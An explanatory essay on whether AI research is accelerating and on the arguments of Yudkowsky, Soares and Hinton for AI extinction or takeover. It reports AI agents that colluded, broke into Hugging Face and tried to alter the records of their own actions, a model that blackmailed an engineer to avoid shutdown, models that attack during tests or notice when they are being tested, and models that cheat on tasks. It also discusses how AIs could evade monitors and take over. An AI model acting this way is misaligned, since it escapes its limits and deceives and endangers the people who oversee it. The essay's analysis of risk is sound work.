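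Data may matter more than the phrase "better algorithms" suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of publicly available designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The models were tiny compared with commercial ones and were tested on fairly easy questions. If the result holds at larger scales, an automated workforce would have to be good at finding, filtering and creating data. AI can filter data, but it can't repeat the gain from collecting the internet's data for the first time.

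### Tasks that AI can't do

A few tasks that are hard to automate can limit how fast the whole job goes. If AI does 90% of a job instantly and people do the other 10% at their usual speed, the job goes ten times as fast, and more AI won't make it any faster. If AI does 99%, the limit is a hundred times as fast.

AI systems still disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport their work. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can complete in hours or days. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result by Tom Davidson and other economists that sufficiently fast automation can overcome the bottlenecks created by tasks AI can't yet do, at least when AI improves both software and hardware. But they found no data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much those tasks would slow research. The bottlenecks may also shrink as AI improves. If AI automates 90% of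 the work, the other 10% stops limiting progress once AI can do that as well.

### Long training runs

A large training run can take three months or more, and adding researchers doesn't make the chips run faster. In the calculation for an *r* of 1.4, software quality doubles in less time than that from the third doubling onward. This could still happen, because a single run can produce more than one doubling, developers can keep improving a model after its initial training, and more efficient training would let them reach the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much these workarounds can help.

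Ord argues that the time each pass around the loop takes, which he calls the generation time, is the neglected factor in the debate. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology might take decades and improving pretraining might take months, while changing the software around a model can take seconds. The fastest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI better, so Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves.

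### The possible shapes of growth

With an *r* of 1.4, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take about 19 months in total. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely good in that time, which is absurd. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the equation breaks down when growth becomes extreme, and Ord examines what might happen instead.

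Ord looks at how the rate of improvement might depend on ability, *A*:

| Rate of improvement | Growth over time |
|---|---|
| Constant | Linear |
| Proportional to √A | Quadratic, so ability quadruples when the elapsed time doubles |
| Proportional to A | Exponential, with a fixed doubling time |
| Proportional to A × log A | Faster than exponential, but never infinite |
| Proportional to A² | Infinite by a fixed date |

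In the usual equation, anything faster than exponential growth becomes infinite by a fixed date. Ord shows that this depends on treating improvement as continuous, whereas real AI development goes in steps. If each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, so ability stays finite however large the steps are.

He considers a more gradual path plausible. Progress would begin at its human-led exponential rate, then accelerate as automation shortened the loop. Once the loop couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as AI approached some limit. That limit could come from the chips, the training data or the basic design of the AI, and it might be well below the highest intelligence physics allows.

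None of this makes the process safe. Even if AI sped up research tenfold and the pace then stayed constant, the world would have to absorb a decade of progress every year. Ord argues mainly against infinite growth, which few researchers expect anyway, and his argument does not rule out a very fast takeoff.

### How much of the research AI already does

AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies. According to Chan and colleagues, AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Code is only part of the work, so the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision is more informative. It rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

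Chan and colleagues give no comparable percentage for OpenAI, but they quote the company's statement that it uses AI assistance "in practically all parts of the company", including to train and evaluate future models. This shows that AI use is widespread there, but not how much of the research AI does.

Much of the work doesn't translate directly into faster progress. In July 2026, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the available estimates of how much AI raises productivity. A survey at Anthropic suggested a factor of about four, and one of METR's own surveys suggested about two. Both relied on self-reports and came with strong caveats. Anthropic also reported an eightfold increase in the amount of code its staff merged each day. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that this implies each researcher's output at least doubled, if the code is as good and as concise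 as before. Others at METR disagreed with his analysis.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A more direct test is whether the models are improving faster. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit METR had unusual access to the company's internal data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks on the investigation, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied unreleased models' test results as well as staffing and computing data.

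METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used this index to estimate a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

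The estimate depends a good deal on the method. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions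 included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check METR's conclusion about them.

Anthropic had been slightly more cautious. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated 1.97 from an indicator in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters if a factor of two triggers a company's safety commitments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low catastrophic risk.

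The speed-up could also come from training models to reason, without AI doing any research. Reasoning models learn, through trial and error, to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that its capability index had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models drove that earlier acceleration and that Anthropic's showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time gain a year later.

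This is a good reason not to read too much into the public scores. It fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025, and it helps explain why the speed-up looks smaller across the whole industry. It is harder to assess against the evidence that METR saw but couldn't publish. Outsiders have fairly good evidence for the acceleration itself, but can only treat the 80% share attributed to AI as an informed guess.

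### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

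The loss curve does not show that AI progress is now seven times as fast, because loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practice tasks and learn from the results. Kaplan (2026) emphasizes this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which publishes Anthropic's own curve. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on the capability index, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

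The capability indices haven't shown a similar break in 2026. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes a hypothesis from METR that could explain the difference. Some models may gain more than others from producing longer answers, which would affect their test scores but not their loss.

The bend in the curve may also reflect OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a backlog of computing power in quick succession. The timing fits this explanation, and data on 13 models from one company can't rule it out, so the loss figures are weaker evidence of AI-driven acceleration than METR's work at Anthropic.

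### What the measurements reveal about r

These measurements support the first half of the loop, in which AI makes researchers more productive. They are much less informative about whether the loop can sustain itself, because research can accelerate for a while with *r* above or below 1.

If a company automates 1% of its research one year and 50% the next, the added AI labor speeds up progress whatever *r* is. Once the company automates 100%, no human work is left to automate, and further acceleration has to come from the AI improving itself. Whether *r* is above 1 matters directly only at that point.

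Estimating *r* requires figures for the amount of research labor as well as the pace of progress. Ignoring the growing difficulty of new ideas, λ is about 1 if AI doubled the pace of progress by doubling the effective workforce, but about 0.5 if that took four times the workforce. The surveys that METR compared put the productivity gain at two to four times, so they can't distinguish between these values, and they provide no information about β. Anthropic and OpenAI have also kept adding chips, whereas *r* here describes what would happen without more of them.

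Chan and colleagues want companies to report how they divide their research spending among human staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers. Those figures would make a better estimate possible. They think the productivity gains haven't yet reached the point where acceleration could sustain itself, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

Ord points out that even very good data on growth over a limited period can't prove that an explosion is coming or rule one out, because the relationship between ability and improvement may change later. If ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, that would be faster than exponential growth, but ability would never become infinite if the pattern continued. A measured *r* of 1.4 would still be strong practical evidence that growth would keep accelerating in the near future, but it wouldn't show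 how long the acceleration would last.

### Compared with classic foom

| | Yudkowsky's scenario, 2008 | Chan and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | One program that rewrites its own code | A company's fleet of AI systems, which build their successors |
| Speed | Hours to weeks | A tenfold increase in pace over about 17 months, if *r* stays near 1.4 |
| Computing power | Large amounts that the AI rents or steals | Roughly what the company already has |
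| Central number | *k*, borrowed from nuclear physics | *r*, estimated from the history of AI research |

The newer argument resembles Christiano's 2021 prediction more closely than it resembles the idea of a program becoming superintelligent in an afternoon. Christiano expected each step to come sooner than the last. Ordinary improvements are enough for this, provided that millions of automated researchers can make them faster than the remaining problems get harder. AI doesn't have to discover some hidden principle of intelligence.

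If the acceleration lasts, the present version would become as fast as classic foom. With *r* at 1.4, the ninth doubling takes about 16 days and the fifteenth would take about three. By then, people would have seen more than a year of acceleration, if the company had told them about it. Training time, a shortage of chips or the limits of the software could slow the process before it gets that fast.

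## From superintelligence to extinction: the argument premise by premise

An intelligence explosion could explain how superintelligence arrives, but not why everyone would then die. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and a long online supplement that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". They think a safe superintelligence is possible, but that researchers might need several generations to learn how to build one.

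Their case comes down to six premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence.
2. Training does not let its makers choose its goals.
3. Almost any goals would lead it to seek survival and control.
4. It could defeat humanity.
5. Keeping people alive would not serve its goals.
6. Its makers get no second try.

The book's title is conditional, so it needs only the last five.

### Someone will build superintelligence

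Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, picks out three reasons from the book: companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and expect to profit from it, AI can speed up its own development, and no known law of physics keeps machines below the human level. MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's summary of its case, adds that AI often passes through the human range quickly. Within a year, Go AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best.

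This premise is most likely to fail for political reasons. Kraus points out that job losses, scams or bioterrorism could alarm the public well before superintelligence exists, and that governments might respond. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that humanity tends to handle shocks badly. But they are campaigning for a worldwide ban, so they can't think government action is hopeless. Their premise is that someone will build superintelligence if nobody stops it, and the recent acceleration at AI companies makes that fairly plausible.

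### Training does not let makers choose the goals

A modern AI consists mostly of numbers that training produces, so engineers don't write goals into it, and nobody can read its goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares call such systems "grown, not crafted".

Researchers divide the alignment problem into outer alignment, which means picking the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting a particular goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment more fundamental. In its view, developers are so far from being able to give an AI a particular goal that they needn't worry yet about picking the wrong one.

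The book's main evidence is an analogy with evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who crave ice cream and use contraception. A taste for sugar was a good guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give AI goals that similarly serve as proxies for what its makers wanted, and that work well until the AI has new options. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten retells their example of Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained by a company to keep users engaged. Once superintelligent, Mink might prefer artificial chat partners to people, or even strings of nonsense that set off its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation does.

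The obvious objection is that current training produces mostly helpful systems. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, points out that models trained to follow instructions on a narrow set of tasks, such as answering questions in English, also follow them in other languages and in programming. The model has already learned from its training text what following an instruction means, so it needs few examples. The post also argues that the evolution analogy supports the opposite conclusion, because most people still want children, and many want them to be genetically their own. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes.

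MIRI replies that good behavior is compatible with many different goals. A person who trains a tiger not to bite hasn't made it care whether people live, and an AI can pass an ethics test without having human values. Training may also reward whatever looks good to the graders. One commenter under the post recalled an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand only appeared to be holding a ball, because that was easier than grasping it and the human graders couldn't tell.

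A test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, supports MIRI on this point. In July 2026 an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during the test, although the institute says no harm resulted. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model the target was real, it attacked no less often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful, so it could recognize the right answer without acting on it.

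There is good evidence that developers can't yet guarantee what goals an AI ends up with, but it's much less clear that those goals will almost always be wrong in a way that matters. Today's systems aren't reliably obedient, but they aren't anything like Mink either, and nobody knows which of these facts better predicts how a superintelligence would behave.

### Almost any goals lead to survival and control

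Yudkowsky and Soares say an AI "wants" something in the sense that a chess program such as Stockfish wants to keep its queen. Stockfish protects the queen because losing it makes winning less likely, not because it feels fear. An AI pursuing a long-term goal will usually do better if it stays switched on, has more resources and keeps that goal. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose goal is to move a ball up a hill. A person standing in the way is an obstacle to this AI, just as a wall would be, and so is anyone who tries to change its goal. Hinton makes a similar argument.

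This reasoning applies much better to an AI that pursues distant results by any means than to one that finishes a limited task and stops. A system that aims to stay within its instructions might accept being switched off. MIRI answers that companies want AI to complete long, difficult projects, and that solving problems over a long period is nearly the same thing as pursuing goals. Nobody would pay much for an AI that gives up at the first obstacle, even though it would be safer.

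Even so, an AI could want resources without wanting to kill anyone. *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* acknowledges that the argument needs a stronger premise, that a wide variety of goals would favor killing all humans if the AI had the opportunity. Most people would find more money and influence useful, but few plan a coup, because it would probably fail and they care about other things. Yudkowsky and Soares think neither restraint would apply to a misaligned superintelligence, so this premise depends on the ones about its goals and its power.

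The Hugging Face intrusion is the best recent evidence that AI can adopt subgoals of this kind. Chan and colleagues describe about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents instead worked together, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions, which would have made oversight harder. The incident makes it hard to maintain that AI would break out of its limits only if it had a survival instinct, though it doesn't show that the agents had any goal beyond the tests.

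### A superintelligence could defeat humanity

MIRI suggests imagining a superintelligence as at least the equal of a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. Each would do about two centuries of thinking every week. The book compares fighting a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 fighting a modern army.

Thinking faster doesn't by itself make physical experiments run faster. MIRI admits this, noting that a car 100 times faster wouldn't make grocery shopping 100 times faster. But it expects a fast-thinking AI to run many simulations and few physical tests, as designers of space probes do, and to prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes that can work and multiply quickly. The AI could also prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed.

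Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Each step gives people a chance to stop it, since AI companies and laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could monitor more capable ones for signs of plotting. Kraus also doubts that an AI only moderately smarter than people could quickly invent microscopic factories that copy themselves.

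That objection is a good one if the AI is early and moderately superhuman, but weaker if the AI keeps improving. Alexander thinks the plot's hacking and plagues are unnecessary anyway. Companies would give AI control of factories and much of the economy because doing so would be profitable. An AI that already ran the power stations would have far fewer defenses to break through.

People might also use several AIs to check one another. Kraus argues that there could be billions of capable AI agents by the time superintelligence arrives, and that many of them might resist a takeover by any single one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this would help people only if some of the AIs cared about them, because otherwise the AIs could do better by agreeing to divide up what humans own. Kraus answers that alignment might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

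How well this works probably depends on how different the AIs are. Copies of one model are likely to share its flaws, and the OpenAI agents cooperated even though they were supposed to work separately. Models from competing companies might be better guards, but if the companies use similar training methods, their models could go wrong in similar ways.

### Keeping people alive would not serve its goals

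MIRI gives three reasons a misaligned superintelligence might kill everyone. It could use the land, energy and matter that people need to live. It could see people as a threat, if only because they might build a rival superintelligence. Or it could kill them as a side effect, for example by building so much industry that the waste heat makes the Earth uninhabitable.

Some economists' reasoning suggests that a superintelligent AI would prefer to trade with people. Suppose an AI can make ten machines or write ten reports in an hour, while a person can make one machine or write five reports. The AI is better at both, but it gives up one machine for every report it writes, while the person gives up only a fifth of a machine. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in writing reports, and both can gain if the person trades reports for machines.

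MIRI replies that trade stops being the best option when the stronger side can gain more by taking what the weaker side has. Horses lost most of their work to cars, and people didn't keep all the surplus horses. In the example, the person needs food and land, and the AI might get more reports by using that land for another data center.

But horses still exist, and Transformer's *Book Review* complains that Yudkowsky and Soares have no compelling explanation of why humans keep monkeys around. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares says the remaining horses survive because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, but giving it that preference is part of the alignment problem.

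An AI that cared about people even slightly might leave them alone, since the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light and an AI able to build throughout the solar system would give up very little by sparing them. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of the supplement, that an AI's other preferences could distort a slight concern for humans. They give two examples, which they don't intend as predictions. The AI might alter people to suit itself, much as conservationists might remove a parasite from nature. Or it might count every animal as a person and make a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber all other animals.

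The reply is better at showing that life under such an AI could be horrible than at showing that everyone would die. In several of their examples, people survive in an altered form, in a simulation or in a small habitat. These outcomes could be existential catastrophes without being extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is much more likely, because they doubt that the AI would care about people at all. But if the claim is literally that everyone dies, this premise needs support more than the other five.

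### There is no second try

In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods. In the first, AI is too weak to kill everyone, so people can run tests and survive the failures. In the second, AI is strong enough that one bad failure kills everyone. Researchers have to align AI in the first period and hope that the alignment lasts into the second. The problem is like that of a country testing a future dictator by letting him run a town. He would know that the townspeople could still throw him out, so the trial would reveal little about how he would behave with an army.

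Yudkowsky develops the point in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* with the story of Viking 1, a NASA lander on Mars. Its engineers knew that nobody could go there to repair it, so they made it possible to update the software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to help the aging battery, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. Yudkowsky argues that a plan for fixing mistakes can fail too, as it would if an AI resisted correction.

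Developers can still learn from the failures of weaker systems, such as the intrusion at Hugging Face and the UK institute's test, because everyone survived them. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* describes how this could continue. Developers would first train AI agents they could trust with research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. Those agents would build a successor trustworthy enough for 24-month tasks, and so on, so no generation would have to align anything much smarter than itself.

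The book replies that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment, and that an AI able to solve it would already be too smart and dangerous to trust. The post answers that an AI only needs to do the next research task honestly, not solve the whole problem. But a commenter pointed out that Claude still cheats on programming tasks that take an hour. Programmers can often check automatically whether code works, but it's much harder to check whether a new training method has made an AI honest or only better at avoiding detection.

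Practice also teaches less if AI behaves differently during tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that models increasingly learn to recognize when someone is evaluating them. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often in its scenario but more often said they were being tested. The improvement could be real, or it could partly reflect that the models are better at recognizing tests.

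A slow takeoff would weaken this premise considerably. Suppose AI goes through 20 generations on the way to superintelligence, and the methods for aligning each generation have a 5% chance of failing on the next. If every failure were fatal, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.95^20, or 36%. If only the last three generations could kill everyone, and people found and fixed all the earlier failures, the chance would be 0.95^3, or 86%. Foom would leave little or no time for those repairs. The 86% figure is optimistic, however, because an AI could conceal a flaw and pass it on to its successors.

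Kraus makes a related criticism, that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why they expect a sharp divide between AI that is safe to study and AI that could kill everyone. If ability increases smoothly, the last safe system may be quite similar to the first dangerous one, so lessons from the safe system should help with the dangerous one.

Yudkowsky answers that his argument never depended on foom, because AI could improve gradually and still reach a point at which losing control would be permanent. The analogy is France's defeat in 1940. France had learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, but the German army came through the Ardennes forest, where the French had expected any advance to be slow. The German battalions crossed the border one after another, but France had no time to rebuild its defenses between them, so it had only one try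 at the war even though it fought many battles.

That is correct, but it doesn't settle how likely people are to fail. A commenter under *Irretrievability* said that Yudkowsky's more careful critics already accept that there will be a first critical try. They disagree with him about how much people can learn beforehand and how much of it will still apply, and the commenter found nothing in the essay to settle this. Yudkowsky's own examples allow for success, since he says space probes succeed more often than not. His case depends on how poorly people understand AI compared with spacecraft. That is a strong point, but more time could improve their understanding.

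### Which premises need foom?

| Premise | Does it need foom? | What a slow takeoff changes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone will build it | No | Governments have longer to stop it |
| Makers can't choose its goals | No | Developers can test and correct more generations |
| It seeks survival and control | No | Very little |
| It could defeat humanity | No, but foom helps | Defenders and rival AIs have time to prepare, but AI may already run much of the economy |
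| Human survival doesn't serve its goals | No | Very little |
| No second try | Not strictly | More failures happen while people can still recover |

Critics have disagreed about how to describe this dependence. *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review of the book, originally tied the book's argument to foom. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to the review, Collier withdrew that wording but still held that the book's scenario requires "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first human-level AI and earlier systems. In the LessWrong discussion of the review, a reader pointed out that Sable, the AI in that scenario, considers improving itself rapidly but decides to wait because it doesn't yet know how to align its own successor.

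Sable becomes dangerous without foom, but only after a sudden jump in intelligence, which occurs when its makers try a new way of running it on many chips at once. Alexander objects that this invented technique happens to produce exactly the sudden change that Yudkowsky and Soares expect and more moderate researchers don't. The argument can work without the technique, but the people in the story would then have more warning and more chances to respond.

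### Multiplying the premises

If all six premises have to be true, the probability of the whole argument is

P(1) × P(2, given 1) × P(3, given 1 and 2) × … × P(6, given all the others).

Even fairly confident answers can produce a modest total:

| Probability of each premise | Probability of all six |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12% |
| 0.80 | 26% |
| 0.90 | 53% |
| 0.95 | 74% |
| 0.99 | 94% |

Yudkowsky objects to this way of reasoning in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

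Yudkowsky thinks people make three mistakes when they estimate an event's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. They don't adjust their later estimates enough after assuming that the earlier stages happened. They overlook other possible ways to reach the same result. They also avoid probabilities near 0 or 1, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

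The first mistake can make a large difference. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is dangerous, so that each premise has a 90% chance of being true, or fairly safe, so that each has a 50% chance. Each premise then has an average probability of 70%. Multiplying six 70% estimates gives 12%, but the correct answer is

½ × 0.9^6 + ½ × 0.5^6 = 27%.

If the first five premises are true, we probably live in the dangerous world, so the sixth has an 88% chance of being true. Someone who wrote down 70% would have made the mistake Yudkowsky describes.

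He is also right that there are other routes to extinction. People might get a second try and fail again, or an AI with little interest in survival might kill everyone by accident. The product is therefore the probability of only one route.

Yudkowsky's claim that people understate the probability of each stage is harder to accept as a general rule. A reader replied that people are usually overconfident, especially about oversimplified models. Another comment quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who recalled that the best forecasters multiplied stages all the time. Silver's forecast is also a single example, which Yudkowsky picked after it had started to go wrong. Multiplying is still sensible if forecasters estimate each stage on the assumption that the earlier ones happened, and add in the other routes.

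Correcting the mistakes can fix a misleadingly low estimate, but it can't justify a high one. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively. If the six premises were the only route to extinction, their probabilities would have to average more than 98% each. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI, which would require about 99.9% for each premise. The evidence on whether an AI would spare anyone, and on how much people can learn from weaker systems, is far too weak to justify probabilities that high.

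Optimists can also find it hard to be confident in all their premises at once. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* led to an exchange with the philosopher Will MacAskill over whether anyone could be more than 90% confident in all the assumptions behind a good outcome. Anyone who isn't has to accept a double-digit chance of ruin. MacAskill answered that the book argues for something far stronger than a 10% risk. Alexander, whose p(doom) is below 25%, also finds it hard to get the chance of the full disaster within a decade below 5–10%.

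Yudkowsky and Soares don't think their policy depends on the higher figure. In *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, also in the supplement, they write that even a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the field. Someone who accepts the 5% estimate could still disagree, but would have to argue that a shutdown would fail, that it would bring worse dangers, or that the benefits of AI are worth the risk.

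## What Hinton believes and why

Hinton's argument starts from a comparison between neural networks and brains, whereas Yudkowsky started from the theory of self-improving machines. Hinton argues first that digital networks may become a better form of intelligence than ours because they can pool what they learn. Second, he expects systems with goals to work out that survival and control help them achieve those goals. Third, he argues that less intelligent things rarely stay in charge of more intelligent ones.

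### What changed his mind in 2023

Hinton had long believed that computer models were less powerful than the brain. He explained why he had changed his mind at a conference in May 2023, shortly after announcing that he was leaving Google, as Brown reports in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*. Language models such as GPT-4 had far fewer connections than a brain, yet he estimated that they held a thousand times as much knowledge as a person, and they were starting to show common sense. Copies of a model could also share what they learned, which people can't do.

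The comparison of knowledge is a bit generous to the models. They contain so much knowledge partly because they were trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and people can still learn many ideas from far fewer examples. But Hinton had good reason to be surprised that a network much smaller than a brain could hold so much.

He also shortened his forecast for general-purpose AI. In a CBS interview published that March, he said that until quite recently he had expected it to take 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, a partial transcript, he wouldn't completely rule out five years.

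### Copies that pool what they learn

A developer can run many copies of the same network and give each one a different part of the training data. Each copy computes a gradient, which is a list of small changes to its connections that would reduce its errors. The computers average the gradients and make the same changes to every copy, so each copy also learns from the data given to the others.

People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring. A change that helped one brain would be meaningless in another, so people have to put what they know into words. In dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), a transcript of a July interview, Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information, while networks with a trillion connections can share trillions of bits at a time. A trillion bits would be ten billion sentences, and someone speaking one every three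 seconds without stopping would need about 950 years to say them all.

That overstates the practical difference. Many of the bits in a gradient are noise or repetition, and a good sentence can convey a lot to a listener who already knows the subject. The pooling also happens mainly during training. In 2023 Hinton said that whenever one model learns something "all the others know it", but a chatbot that learns a fact from one user doesn't normally pass it on to copies talking to other users. Still, pooling lets a single model learn from much of the internet, and no human group has an equivalent.

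Hinton adds that digital minds are in a sense immortal, because another computer can run the same network if the first one breaks. He told the 2023 conference that humanity might be a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence, and that AI might keep people around for a while to run the power stations.

### From goals to control

Hinton uses subgoals to explain why a better form of intelligence might want to harm people. Someone who wants to get from Switzerland to North America first has to reach an airport, and an AI agent has to be able to set itself similar subgoals to be useful. He then argues, as MIRI does, that power and survival help with nearly any goal. Hinton stresses that the AI would arrive at self-preservation by reasoning, not instinct.

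Hinton is less sure than MIRI that greater intelligence makes AI more dangerous. In an example he gave the *Atlantic* in September 2026, people ask an AI to reduce the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). A moderately intelligent agent might conclude that the best method is to get rid of people, but a really smart one would realize that people wanted less carbon dioxide so that they could live in a better world.

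MIRI would reply that an AI can understand what people meant without caring about it. Hinton mostly agrees, since he said that present systems mainly pursue whatever goal they have rather than look after people. He also thinks that even a very benevolent superintelligence would often take control from people "because that's the way to get stuff done". His argument therefore supports a prediction of AI takeover more directly than one of extinction.

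Hinton often cites a model that tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to turn it off. Anthropic staged that situation in a test, inventing a company and a secret for the model to exploit, so it shows more about what a model can do under pressure than about what it usually does. He also cites the Hugging Face intrusion, which is better evidence because nobody had set it up to elicit misbehavior.

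### Who controls whom

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Hinton compared people supervising a superintelligence to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult", except that the gap in intelligence could be much greater. According to Field's *‘Sock puppets’* (2026), he said there are few examples in nature of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

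Hinton is talking about gaps in intelligence much larger than those among people, like the gap between people and other animals. There are exceptions among people, such as politicians who direct physicists and shareholders who can dismiss a brilliant executive. But these people are all of roughly similar intelligence, and laws and institutions back up the ones in charge.

The comparison with nature has a different weakness, because no animal designed the smarter creature it had to live with, whereas people have some influence over an AI's goals. MIRI and its critics disagree about how much influence people have, and examples from nature can't show who is right.

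### The numbers he has given

Since 2024, Hinton has usually given a probability of 10% to 20%, but he has applied that range to different events and time periods.

| Date | What he said | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "Not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| 2024 | More than 50% in his own view, or 10–20% allowing for other people's | "The existential threat" | None given |
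| December 2024 | 10–20%, up from an earlier 10% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | None given |
| July 2025 | About 20% | AI kills everyone | 20 years |
| December 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes over the world | None given |
| August 2026 | 10–20% | Societal collapse | None given |
| September 2026 | 10% is not an unreasonable estimate | AI kills everyone | About 10 years |
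| November 2026 | "A significant chance" | AI exterminates humanity | None given |

Sometimes the interviewer supplied the figure. In July 2025, one suggested 20% within 20 years, and Hinton answered "more or less, yes", adding that such numbers are "just gut feelings". In a December 2025 CNN interview, the host read out the 10–20% figure and Hinton agreed that it is a very real fear, according to sozai.app's machine transcript, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton warns AI has ‘progres…*.

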